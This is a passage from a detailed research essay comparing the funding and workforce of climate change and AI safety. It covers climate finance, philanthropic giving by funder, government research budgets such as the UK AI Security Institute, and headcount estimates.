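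Even after the discount, climate change scored only 2 out of 12 for neglectedness. On the logarithmic scale, two points represent a factor of ten, and a problem that receives $10 billion a year scores 2, so the score matches the bottom of the discounted range. The undiscounted range starts at $100 billion, which would score 0. Martin Hare Robertson's update first proposed raising the score to 6, then settled on 4. He favored a higher score mainly because of how much money the problem needs, not because he thought less of the spending was additional.

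Applying the same tenfold discount to CPI's 2024 total would leave about $200 billion, which is coincidentally close to the $185 billion of grants and concessional loans. The discount was a rough judgement about the clean-energy industry when it was smaller and less profitable, and it accounted for more than the motive for spending.

### Does profitable investment make the field more crowded?

The best argument for counting profitable investment is that it cuts emissions. A solar farm prevents the same amount of carbon dioxide whether its owner cares about the climate or only about money.

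Profitable investment also uses up easy opportunities. If a donor wanted to pay for an ordinary solar farm in a rich country, banks would probably already be willing to finance it. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that rapid progress is limited to sectors where the economics are already favourable, as we would expect if investors take the profitable projects first and leave the difficult ones. A donor who ignored this investment might overestimate how much easy work remains.

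But the total is a poor guide to how well funded the difficult parts are. Abraham and colleagues cite UN estimates that changes to energy systems could cut emissions by 12.2 billion tonnes by 2030, and changes to farming, forestry and other land use could cut them by 8 billion. In 2024, energy received $952 billion of mitigation finance, while farming, forestry, fisheries and other land use received $8 billion. Another $100 billion for solar farms would make climate change look less neglected, but it would hardly affect what a donor could achieve by protecting forests.

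Private sources supplied 65% of mitigation finance in 2024, but only about $4 billion of the $64 billion for adaptation, or 6%. CPI's records of private adaptation spending are incomplete, so the real share is probably higher. These figures are consistent with the Policy Center for the New South's argument that private investors seek returns regardless of adaptation needs. If a donor pays for flood warnings in a poor country, private investors probably wouldn't have paid for them otherwise.

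For a neglectedness comparison, the case against counting profitable investment is stronger. AI safety figures count money by its purpose, so the climate figure should do the same as far as possible. Profitable investment still matters, but 80,000 Hours' framework already accounts for it in the solvability score. Counting it under neglectedness too would lower climate change's score twice for the same investment.

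### How far the headline shrinks

CPI's $2.0 trillion is the natural starting point for the full-cost rule. Applying the rule consistently would give a higher total, because for some energy-efficient equipment CPI counts only the extra cost rather than the full cost.

Nobody publishes a complete extra-cost total, but the figures above give a rough range. Replacing CPI's transport figure with the IEA's lowers the total by $180 billion, to about $1.8 trillion. The largest remaining item is $899 billion for renewable power and fuels. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that electricity from large solar farms was 41% cheaper in 2024 than the cheapest fossil-fuel alternative, so many of these projects have no extra cost over their lifetimes. Removing the whole $899 billion would leave about $0.9 trillion, but this removes too much because some renewable projects and fuels cost more than fossil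 fuels.

Additional spending is much less certain. If all the grants and concessional loans were additional and nothing else was, additional spending would total $185 billion. If a tenth of the remaining $1,823 billion was also additional, the total would be about $370 billion. If half was, it would be about $1.1 trillion. These shares are illustrative, and the true figure could lie outside this range.

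| Rule | Climate spending in 2024 | Share of CPI's total | Multiple of $1 billion for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | about $2.0 trillion | 100% | 2,000 |
| Extra cost | roughly $0.9–1.8 trillion | 45–90% | 900–1,800 |
| Additional spending | perhaps $0.2–1.1 trillion | 10–55% | 200–1,100 |

The last row is the closest match for the AI safety figure, although AI companies would do some of their safety work for commercial reasons anyway.

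## How does charitable giving to the two causes compare?

Gifts are easier to compare than investments, because donors to either cause don't expect to earn their money back. The gap in giving is far smaller. Donors gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), the latest survey by a foundation that makes climate grants and tracks other donors' giving. That is less than 1% of CPI's total for climate finance. AI safety received roughly $240 million in 2024 and $500 million in 2025, and could receive $1.5 billion in 2026 if funders carry out their plans.

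### Climate giving

Menon and Dooley (2026) report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* that foundations gave about $6 billion of the 2024 total, 30% more than in 2023 and over twice as much as in 2020. Individuals gave the other $5.7–12.4 billion, and the range in the total comes entirely from the range in this estimate.

*Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) describes how ClimateWorks estimates giving by foundations and by individuals. More than 90 leading climate foundations supply data on their giving, and ClimateWorks fills gaps from tax filings and foundations' websites. It has no comparable records for individuals, because tax rules and the available data vary so much between countries, so two research firms estimated the total. For 2023 their midpoint was about $10.5 billion, not counting very large gifts, which they put at $215 million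 to $1.9 billion. After its own checks, ClimateWorks settled on $5–11 billion with the large gifts included. The firms' midpoint is near the top of that range, so ClimateWorks apparently thought the midpoint was more likely to be too high than too low.

ClimateWorks also reports that climate mitigation received about 2.1% of all charitable giving in 2024, passing 2% for the first time. That percentage seems to be based on the top of the $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion range. Esmaeili and colleagues put giving to all causes at $885 billion in 2023. If the 2024 total was at least as large, $18.4 billion would be at most 2.1% of it and $11.7 billion at most 1.3%.

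Adaptation funding is counted separately. Hitt, Esmaeili and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Foundation funding for climate change adaptation and resilience 2025* that foundations gave about $870 million to adaptation in 2024. They used the records of 40 foundations and don't claim to have found all the funding. More detailed data raised the 2023 figure to $790 million, from $600–700 million in an earlier survey.

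Some of this money may be existing spending relabelled as climate funding, as with the aid budgets discussed earlier. The Gates Foundation committed $1.4 billion between 2022 and 2025 to help small farmers adapt to climate change. Hitt and colleagues describe this as part of the foundation's long-standing agricultural work, reframed around resilience.

Adding the adaptation figure brings foundation giving to $6.9 billion and all climate giving to $12.6–19.3 billion, although that range still omits what individuals gave for adaptation. ClimateWorks has no totals for 2025 yet, but Menon sees early signs that giving held steady or rose.

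The work that climate donors fund is also closer to AI safety work than building a solar farm is. From 2019 to 2023, climate foundations spent heavily on public campaigning, legal work and diplomacy. For example, more than 20 philanthropies set up the Global Methane Hub in 2021 with $223 million. It has helped develop tools for enforcing methane rules, such as satellites that find leaks.

### AI safety giving, funder by funder

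AI safety has so few large funders that their donations can be added up one by one. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and many are rough.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, documented so far | 2026, plan or projection for the full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | at least 352 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 177 | 350 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | no figure | up to 100 |
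| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | no figure | 20–40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | no figure | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no figure | 3 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | no figure | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | no figure | 4 |
| **Total** | **about 500** | **at least 530** | **about 1,540** |
| OpenAI Foundation, "AI resilience" only | 0 | over 130 | 250 |

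Coefficient Giving's row is the best supported. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

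Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. It directed more than $60 million to AI work in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Its running total since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, an increase of $177 million. The table's $350 million is roughly double that increase, but the second half of the year may not match the first.

The old running total also looks a little low. If $60 million of the $89 million was from 2025, only $29 million is left for the previous seven years, and 2024 alone could account for nearly all of that. Longview may have added some older grants to the total late. If so, the real increase in 2026 was smaller than it appears.

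Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, but it also supports work on animal welfare and democracy, so AI safety may not get all of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025, including roughly $29 million for AI. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 AI safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, but its figure for 2026 is little more than a guess.

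Spending by the smaller funds is harder to estimate. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised about $30 million over three years but hasn't reported how much it has spent, so the table uses the average amount raised per year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, has published no payout report since early 2024. Large errors in these rows would hardly change the total.

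### Why the OpenAI Foundation is below the line

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could change this comparison more than any other funder. Its assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. It gave away only about $41 million that year. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars.

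Most of what it has announced isn't AI safety. Nearly all its 2025 giving went to 208 community groups, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Its 2026 commitments include:

- $250 million to help workers and economies cope with disruption from AI, as Quartz (2026) reported.
- More than $125 million for health datasets, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced.
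- $100 million for life sciences, including research on Alzheimer's disease.
- $50 million for another 163 community nonprofits, which the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists.

These add up to $525 million. The foundation's original $1 billion pledge was for health research and AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. The foundation had granted just $7.6 million in 2024 (both from Beaty (2026), *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, Associated Press).

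The part closest to AI safety is the AI resilience programme. Its head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in mid-2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants under it. But Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas for the programme: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation hasn't published the split, but equal shares would give model safety about $33 million. The $250 million in the table is a guess at what the whole programme might give in 2026.

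### How far the total could be off

The biggest problem with comparing the totals is that ClimateWorks and Coefficient count grants at different times. ClimateWorks counts a grant as the foundation pays it, so a $50 million gift spread over ten years adds $5 million a year. Coefficient counts the full amount when it commits the money. In 2026 its grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Under ClimateWorks' method, these grants would count as about $23 million and $35 million a year.

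In a fast-growing field, the amount committed in a year can be much larger than the amount paid. If Coefficient paid half of every grant in the year of the commitment and half in the next, it would have paid about $260 million in 2025 (half of the $351 million committed that year plus half of the $168 million committed in 2024) and would pay about $675 million in 2026. The field's totals would then fall to roughly $410 million for 2025 and $1.2 billion for 2026.

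Gifts made through advisers may also be counted twice. Longview counts money that it recommends, but the donor may report the same gift. The same can happen with Coefficient, which also directs other people's money. In the worst case, all of Longview's giving also appears in other rows, and the total is too high by $60 million (12%) for 2025 and $350 million (23%) for 2026.

Regranting causes a similar problem when one fund gives to another, which passes the money on. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, gets part of its money from Jaan Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose giving already appears in other rows. The effect on the total is small, because the five smallest funds in the table account for only $43 million of the 2026 projection. If all of that were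 double-counted, the total would fall by 3%.

Adding up what research groups receive can also miscount charitable giving. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its main supporters as Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. If CSET, a policy centre that Open Philanthropy funded, passed some of that money on to FAR.AI, adding the two organisations' incomes would count it twice. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, supports the AI Safety Fund, so some of the fund's money may belong with company spending.

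Climate giving has the same double-counting problem on a larger scale. ClimateWorks itself has passed on more than $2 billion since 2008 and works with over 80 funders, although it says it takes significant measures to avoid double counting.

Other errors make the AI safety total too low. Coefficient doesn't publish all its grants, and a count of those it did publish in 2025 under two relevant funds comes to about $400 million, above its own figure of $351 million. One of the two funds covers global catastrophic risks more generally, which may explain the difference. The table also leaves out foundations that make only occasional AI safety grants. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes one such grant, to test how well AI benchmark scores track real abilities in a biology lab. The table also omits small individual donors,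 whom the climate range includes.

### The ratio, narrow and broad

What counts as AI safety spending is partly subjective. The OpenAI Foundation treats biosecurity as part of AI resilience, while Coefficient reports it separately. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, plans to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on society, in areas such as work, education and democracy. Most of that has little to do with catastrophic risk, but someone totaling the money spent on making AI go well might include it.

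The narrow definition covers the funders in the table except the OpenAI Foundation. Their giving for 2024 comes to about $240 million: $168 million from Coefficient, roughly $30 million each from Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $16 million from smaller funds. This total is probably a little low because it includes nothing for Macroscopic or Schmidt Sciences.

The broad definition adds three things:

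- Coefficient's biosecurity grants, which were $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million so far in 2026.
- Everything the OpenAI Foundation gives outside health and life sciences, which could reach $550 million in 2026.
- $100 million for Humanity AI in 2026, assuming it spends its money evenly.

| Year and definition | AI giving | Climate foundations' giving as a multiple | All climate giving as a multiple |
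|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, narrow | $240 million | 29 | 53–80 |
| 2024, broad | $280 million | 25 | 45–69 |
| 2025, narrow | $500 million | 14 | 25–39 |
| 2025, broad | $610 million | 11 | 21–32 |
| 2026, narrow, projected | $1.5 billion | 5 | 8–13 |
| 2026, broad, projected | $2.3 billion | 3 | 5–8 |

Every row uses climate giving for 2024 because no later total exists. That total includes adaptation. If climate foundations had increased their giving by 30% in each of 2025 and 2026, the narrow ratio for 2026 would be 8 instead of 5. Counting Coefficient's payments instead of its commitments would raise that ratio from 5 to 6.

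The foundation column is the fairer comparison because the AI figures consist almost entirely of giving by foundations and very wealthy donors. Even the highest ratio in the table, 80, is far below the ratio of 2,000 between all climate finance and $1 billion for AI safety.

The larger ratio is still useful for some purposes, because governments and companies also work on both problems and a donor should care about what they do. But a donor is often choosing between two nonprofits that depend on gifts, and other donors are the most likely to have already funded the best such nonprofits.

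### Is it still a few hundred million dollars?

People have called AI safety a tiny field for so long that the funding figures they quote are often out of date. One estimate put the field's total funding at about $9 million in 2017. Stephen McAleese's later overviews of the field's funding became a common source for such figures. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* quotes an estimate that Open Philanthropy alone spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, which probably made it the largest funder of such work in the world.

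Coefficient's figure for the next year, $168 million, is almost four times as high. Some of the difference is growth, but the two figures may also cover different work, since Coefficient includes security and field-building. The safest way to measure growth is to use only Coefficient's figures, which doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026.

The estimate of "a few hundred million dollars a year" was right for charitable giving to AI safety in 2024 and still roughly fits 2025, when giving was $400–500 million, depending on whether one counts payments or commitments. It is too low for 2026, when Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion. Gifts alone would then exceed even the 80,000 Hours chart's deliberately high figure of $1 billion.

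### One funder against dozens

Coefficient supplied about 70% of AI safety giving in 2025 on the narrow definition, and would supply about 65% in 2026. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its dependence on them is slowly falling. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That was out of about $1 billion across all its causes. If Coefficient's AI safety money came from the same mix of donors, Good Ventures would have provided around $280 million of it in 2025, more than half of what the field received.

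Climate giving has a much broader base. Individuals supply between half and two-thirds of the money for mitigation, and no foundation dominates the rest the way Coefficient dominates AI safety. Even the Rockefeller Foundation's pledge of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, about 3% of what foundations give for mitigation. Adaptation giving looks more concentrated. If the Gates Foundation spread its $1.4 billion evenly over four years, it gave $350 million a year, equal to 40% of the 2024 total.

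A few people's decisions can therefore change the AI safety figures a lot. If Coefficient were giving the same amount in 2026 as in 2025, the field's projected total would be about $0.9 billion, and climate foundations would be giving 8 times as much instead of 5 times. Coefficient has also made its decisions faster and less centralised. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

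Concentration also affects what a new donor achieves. Someone who gives $1 million to a group that Coefficient would otherwise have funded frees $1 million of Coefficient's money, so the effect depends on what Coefficient does with it. To add something different, the donor has to find good work that Coefficient has missed or turned down. Such work should exist, because Coefficient says it expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones. A climate donor faces the same question, but about dozens of foundations.

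## How do government research budgets compare?

Governments spend roughly 300 times as much on research into clean energy and the climate as on AI safety, though the true ratio could be from 50 to 600. This gap is narrower than the one in total climate finance but much wider than the one in charitable giving. The climate figure is fairly well documented, but the AI figure depends mainly on one British institute.

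### Energy research

*The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (IEA, 2026) puts worldwide government spending on energy research and development (R&D) at $55 billion in 2024, up 70% since 2015 after inflation. This includes demonstration projects, the first large plants that companies build to prove that a technology works. Energymagz, a trade site, reports an IEA estimate that spending fell 2% in 2025, which still rounds to $55 billion.

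The IEA estimates that 78% of governments' 2024 spending on energy research, or about $43 billion, went to low-emissions technologies. It normally treats nuclear power as low-emissions, so the $43 billion presumably includes nuclear research. In the IEA's mostly rich member countries, nuclear received 20% of public energy research spending in 2024. If the share is the same worldwide, leaving nuclear out would lower the $43 billion to about $32 billion.

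Fossil fuels received 6% of member countries' research budgets in 2022, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer*. Some of that was climate work, because the IEA used to count carbon capture as fossil fuel research. The May 2026 edition of the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* gives carbon capture its own category, but research on methane leaks from oil, gas and coal still counts as fossil fuel research.

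The $55 billion is mostly grants and omits loans, equity stakes, guarantees and tax breaks, which the IEA says are worth billions of dollars a year. The IEA's database also draws on central or federal budgets and state-owned companies, so it can omit state and provincial spending. The IEA makes its own estimate for China, and a significant share of that estimate is research by state-owned companies. The IEA may also count some of this research in its separate total for corporate research.

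A recent correction shows how uncertain the total is. The IEA raised its figure for the EU budget's 2023 spending on energy research from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion by adding money for a fusion project, a hydrogen partnership and awards from the EU's Innovation Fund. Some of those awards support factories for early commercial products, which many people wouldn't call research. The $6.3 billion correction is about 40 times what all governments together probably spend on AI safety in a year.

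### Climate science

Energy research doesn't include the study of the climate itself. US agencies report their spending on that through the US Global Change Research Program, and the official total was about $4 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)*. Each agency decides which of its spending to report. The programme has published no total for later years, so this series doesn't show the effect of the recent cuts.

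Congress cut research funding much less than the Trump administration proposed. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of climate research along with most other sciences. Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Eos' *Science escapes largest cuts in latest budget bills* describes the spending package as preserving most, but not all, funding for key climate, weather and energy programmes.

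The administration then asked for about $4.0 billion for the foundation in 2027. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Senate appropriators instead proposed modest increases for the foundation and for NASA's science programmes, while the House was harsher. *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026) explains that the senators' draft also keeps the research office of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, which they have now refused twice to abolish. The deadline for a deal is December 11.

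Scientists can lose their jobs even when Congress protects the budget, because agencies can cancel grants, close offices or spend more slowly than planned. *Cuts, evictions, and job losses* (Sobel, 2026) gives a first-hand account of this period from Columbia University. The $4 billion for climate science may therefore be too high for 2026, but even a large error would hardly change the total, most of which is for energy. The US federal budget for energy research did shrink, by 8% in 2025, according to EERA, an alliance of European energy research organisations.

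### AI safety institutes and grants

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research on controlling them, has the largest documented budget of its kind. The budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025/26, or about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates. The UK science ministry's plan, DSIT (2025), allotted £60 million for each following year through 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations.

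A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, without specifying the period it covers. The money would raise the annual budget to £90 million if spread over the four years of the earlier plan, or raise a single year's budget to £180 million if the institute received it all in that year.

The same package includes £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £130 million for two cyber defence projects, which deal with dangers that AI could make worse. The estimates below leave these sums out because a laboratory that uses AI to spot disease outbreaks is also useful against natural outbreaks, and most of the cyber money is for applying AI rather than making it safe.

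Smaller British programmes are easy to count twice. The institute's Challenge Fund has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That money is probably already part of the institute's budget. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, started in 2025 with about £15 million. Some of that came from companies and from Schmidt Sciences, whose giving is already included in the charitable totals. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has a separate budget, has committed £59 million over several years to its Safeguarded AI programme.

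The American equivalent of the UK institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million to expand this work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. NIST's own figure for CAISI is $11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The UK therefore spends about eight times as much on its institute as the US does on CAISI.

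The administration has asked for $28 million for CAISI in 2027, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. Not all of the $28 million would be for safety. Gates and Szakal list testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats among its purposes, but also the global adoption of American AI and the analysis of Chinese models. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

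Budgets elsewhere are smaller or harder to isolate. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Japan, South Korea and Singapore placed theirs inside existing public bodies, so the institutes' costs are mixed with their hosts'. The EU's AI Office both enforces the AI Act and promotes the use of AI, so only part of its budget pays for safety work. China has no comparable published figure.

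National science agencies also fund some research labelled as AI safety. In 2023, for example, the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. Many other grants for making AI reliable or secure would count as AI safety research under a loose definition.

### The ratio

The UK and US institutes, the only two national institutes with clear current budgets, have a combined budget of $100 million a year. The central estimate below adds $50 million for all other government funding, including science grants. This second figure is a guess, but Canada's institute and Safeguarded AI could account for about half of it.

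| Estimate | Climate and energy research, per year | Public AI safety spending, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratio | $20 billion: IEA member countries only, without nuclear or fossil fuels | $400 million: UK institute at £180 million, all of NIST's $55 million for AI, $100 million elsewhere | 50 |
| Central | $47 billion: low-emissions energy research worldwide, plus $4 billion for US climate science | $150 million: UK institute at £66 million, CAISI at $11 million, $50 million elsewhere | about 300 |
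| Highest ratio | $59 billion: all energy research worldwide, plus $4 billion for US climate science | $100 million: UK institute and CAISI only | about 600 |

The energy figures are for 2024, the climate science figure is for 2023, and the AI figures are for 2025 to 2027. The $20 billion is based on a total of $26.8 billion for IEA member countries, reported in GreentechLead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation*. The comparison excludes China on both sides because there is only a rough estimate for Chinese energy research and no figure for Chinese AI research.

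Total climate finance is about 13,000 times the same $150 million. Comparing only research spending, which leaves out most of the construction, makes the ratio more than 40 times smaller.

Even research budgets pay for some construction. The IEA notes that early research money goes mostly on salaries, while equipment takes a growing share as a technology gets closer to the market. Many energy projects also reach a stage where they are too risky for banks and too expensive for ordinary research grants or venture capital, and some of the largest government programmes exist to fund that stage. A trial plant for low-carbon steel can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and test one idea. AI safety researchers need expensive computing power, but most of their projects cost far less than such a plant. The ratio of 300 therefore overstates the difference in how many ideas governments are paying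 to test.

The UK figures are easier to compare because they all come from one ministry, DSIT. It allotted £310 million for 2025/26 to the Met Office, the national weather and climate service, a little under five times as much as it gave the AI Security Institute. Much of the Met Office's work is ordinary weather forecasting, so this ratio overstates the gap. But the UK also spends unusually heavily on AI safety, so the gap would be wider in most other countries.

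Charitable donors gave about $500 million to AI safety in 2025, more than three times the central estimate for governments. In climate change, by contrast, public research budgets alone are more than twice as large as all charitable giving for climate.

### Why governments pay for energy research

Governments would probably spend much of the $43 billion even without climate change. In an IEA survey of energy experts and practitioners, 80% put energy security among the top three drivers of innovation in 2025, ahead of greenhouse gas emissions. Public money also helped develop floating plants that liquefy natural gas, which made it easier to sell a fossil fuel.

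In 1980, when governments were worried about oil supplies and climate change was hardly a political issue, IEA members spent about 0.1% of GDP on energy research. Today they spend a little under 0.05%. Excluding nuclear, the share was about 0.04% then and is slightly lower now. Fossil fuels received a much larger part of the money in the 1980s, so concern about climate change has probably changed what research governments fund more than how much they spend.

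Energy research also tends to pay for itself. The most complete evaluations, which the IEA summarises, followed several American programmes over decades and found benefits to the US economy of at least three times the cost. Some work on wind, geothermal energy and efficient buildings returned several hundred dollars for each dollar spent. The programmes that people choose to evaluate may be better than average, so these returns may not be typical. But they could still persuade a finance ministry that doesn't care about the climate. Private companies also often share the cost, since they hope to sell the result.

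Some AI safety research has commercial value too, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data. Research on preventing a rare catastrophe is harder to sell, because most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers and nobody can show afterwards that it prevented a disaster. That is a good reason for governments to fund it, but it also means fewer groups have a reason to support it in budget negotiations. If we counted only the energy research that governments fund because of climate change, the ratio would be below 300, perhaps far below.

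### What research budgets leave out

A government can also make other people spend money. Suppose a regulator costs $20 million a year to run and sets an efficiency standard that adds $300 to the price of a fridge. If a million households buy one that year, they spend an extra $300 million, but the public budget records only the $20 million. Similarly, a $20 million AI regulator could require ten companies to spend an extra $30 million each on safety tests. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks at their own expense.

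Governments can also get companies to contribute without a law. According to HM Treasury, the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will cost the government £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits may cost the companies much less than their face value, but they don't appear in any research budget.

For now, research budgets probably understate government effort on climate change by more than they understate effort on AI safety. Many countries have had carbon prices, fuel standards and building codes for years, while binding rules on advanced AI are new and few. Governments also spend heavily on clean energy outside research. The IEA's *Government energy spending* puts their spending on buildings alone, mostly on insulation and electric heating, at $56 billion in 2025, about as much as the world's public budget for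 energy research.

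## How many people work on each problem?

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed public count, but 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand. Nobody has made an equivalent count for climate change. The best substitute is to compare the number of research papers. By that measure, climate change gets roughly six to nine times as much research as AI safety when both are broadly defined.

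Headcounts can include work that spending totals miss. Grant totals may leave out a professor who studies AI safety on an ordinary university salary, and they leave out the scientists who volunteer to write UN climate reports. Skilled people may also be scarcer than money. If a field has more funding than its people can use, one more good researcher adds more than money for another salary would. Headcounts also help people choosing a career, who want to know how many others already do the work.

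### From 300 to a few thousand

In 2022, Hilton estimated for 80,000 Hours that about 300 people worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something equally bad and permanent. About two-thirds did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy. Hilton did not count people who were still training for the field or who, like Hilton, only wrote about it. The 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 to 1,500.

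80,000 Hours raised the estimate to 400 that December, because it had improved the method, not because the field had grown. It now combined three estimates of full-time equivalents, so that two people working half-time count as one:

| Starting point | Technical | Strategy, policy and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field | 196 | 151 |
| Gavin Leech's earlier estimate, which includes a share of academic computer science | 580 | 100 |
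| Stephen McAleese's list of organisations | 267 | 81 |

The geometric mean of each column (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is about 310 for technical work and 107 for the rest, for a total of roughly 400 people. The technical estimate that includes academics is two to three times as high as the other two. 80,000 Hours also guessed that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

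*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that 620 people did technical AI safety work at 68 active organisations, and 489 people worked at 45 organisations on policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese used an AI research tool to find the organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year.

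Individual entries are rough. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, so its total is either 10 or 40 too high. The policy list counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre where, according to a researcher there, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant. Mistakes like these don't change the overall picture much.

The estimate for company teams affects the total more. McAleese estimated that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 105 people, based partly on the research they publish. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, also made a rough estimate of safety staffing at AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports Olson's estimate as about 373 people at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Using that figure instead would raise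 McAleese's total to nearly 1,400.

About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 25. The higher figure probably reflects a broader definition. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, also gave a figure of about 200 when he testified in court in 2026. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, the teams he described include one that writes the specification for how OpenAI's models should behave and others that carry out investigations. Some of that work reduces the risk of catastrophe, and some is ordinary product safety that any large software company needs.

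80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that 1,100 may be too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. It estimates "a few thousand people", but that figure covers all the most important risks from advanced AI and has no published calculation. Todd is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone (the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers didn't intend). That is hard to reconcile with the 80,000 Hours career guide, which still gives about 1,000 for alignment and control.

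The spending figures support the higher estimate. Without company staff, McAleese's count is about 1,000 people. Donors paid out perhaps $410 million for AI safety in 2025, and governments spend about $150 million a year, so the total is about $560,000 for each person counted. If each person cost $200,000 to $300,000, including overheads, that money would support 1,900 to 2,800 people. This is only a rough check, since some of the money buys computing power and private investors fund some of the organisations on the list.

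Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, but according to Todd they hadn't come out. If McAleese's trend continued, the technical total would have reached about 750 by September 2026. It could be higher, because charitable funding has grown much faster than 21% a year, and 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Under Hilton's definition, they count only once they start working in the field.

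Even by the lower figures, someone who joins AI safety today is more like the 1,000th or 3,000th person to work on the problem than the 100th, which weakens 80,000 Hours' contrast between the 100th person and the 100,000th. If returns are logarithmic, the 3,000th person adds a thirtieth as much as the 100th did.

### How much do uncounted academics add?

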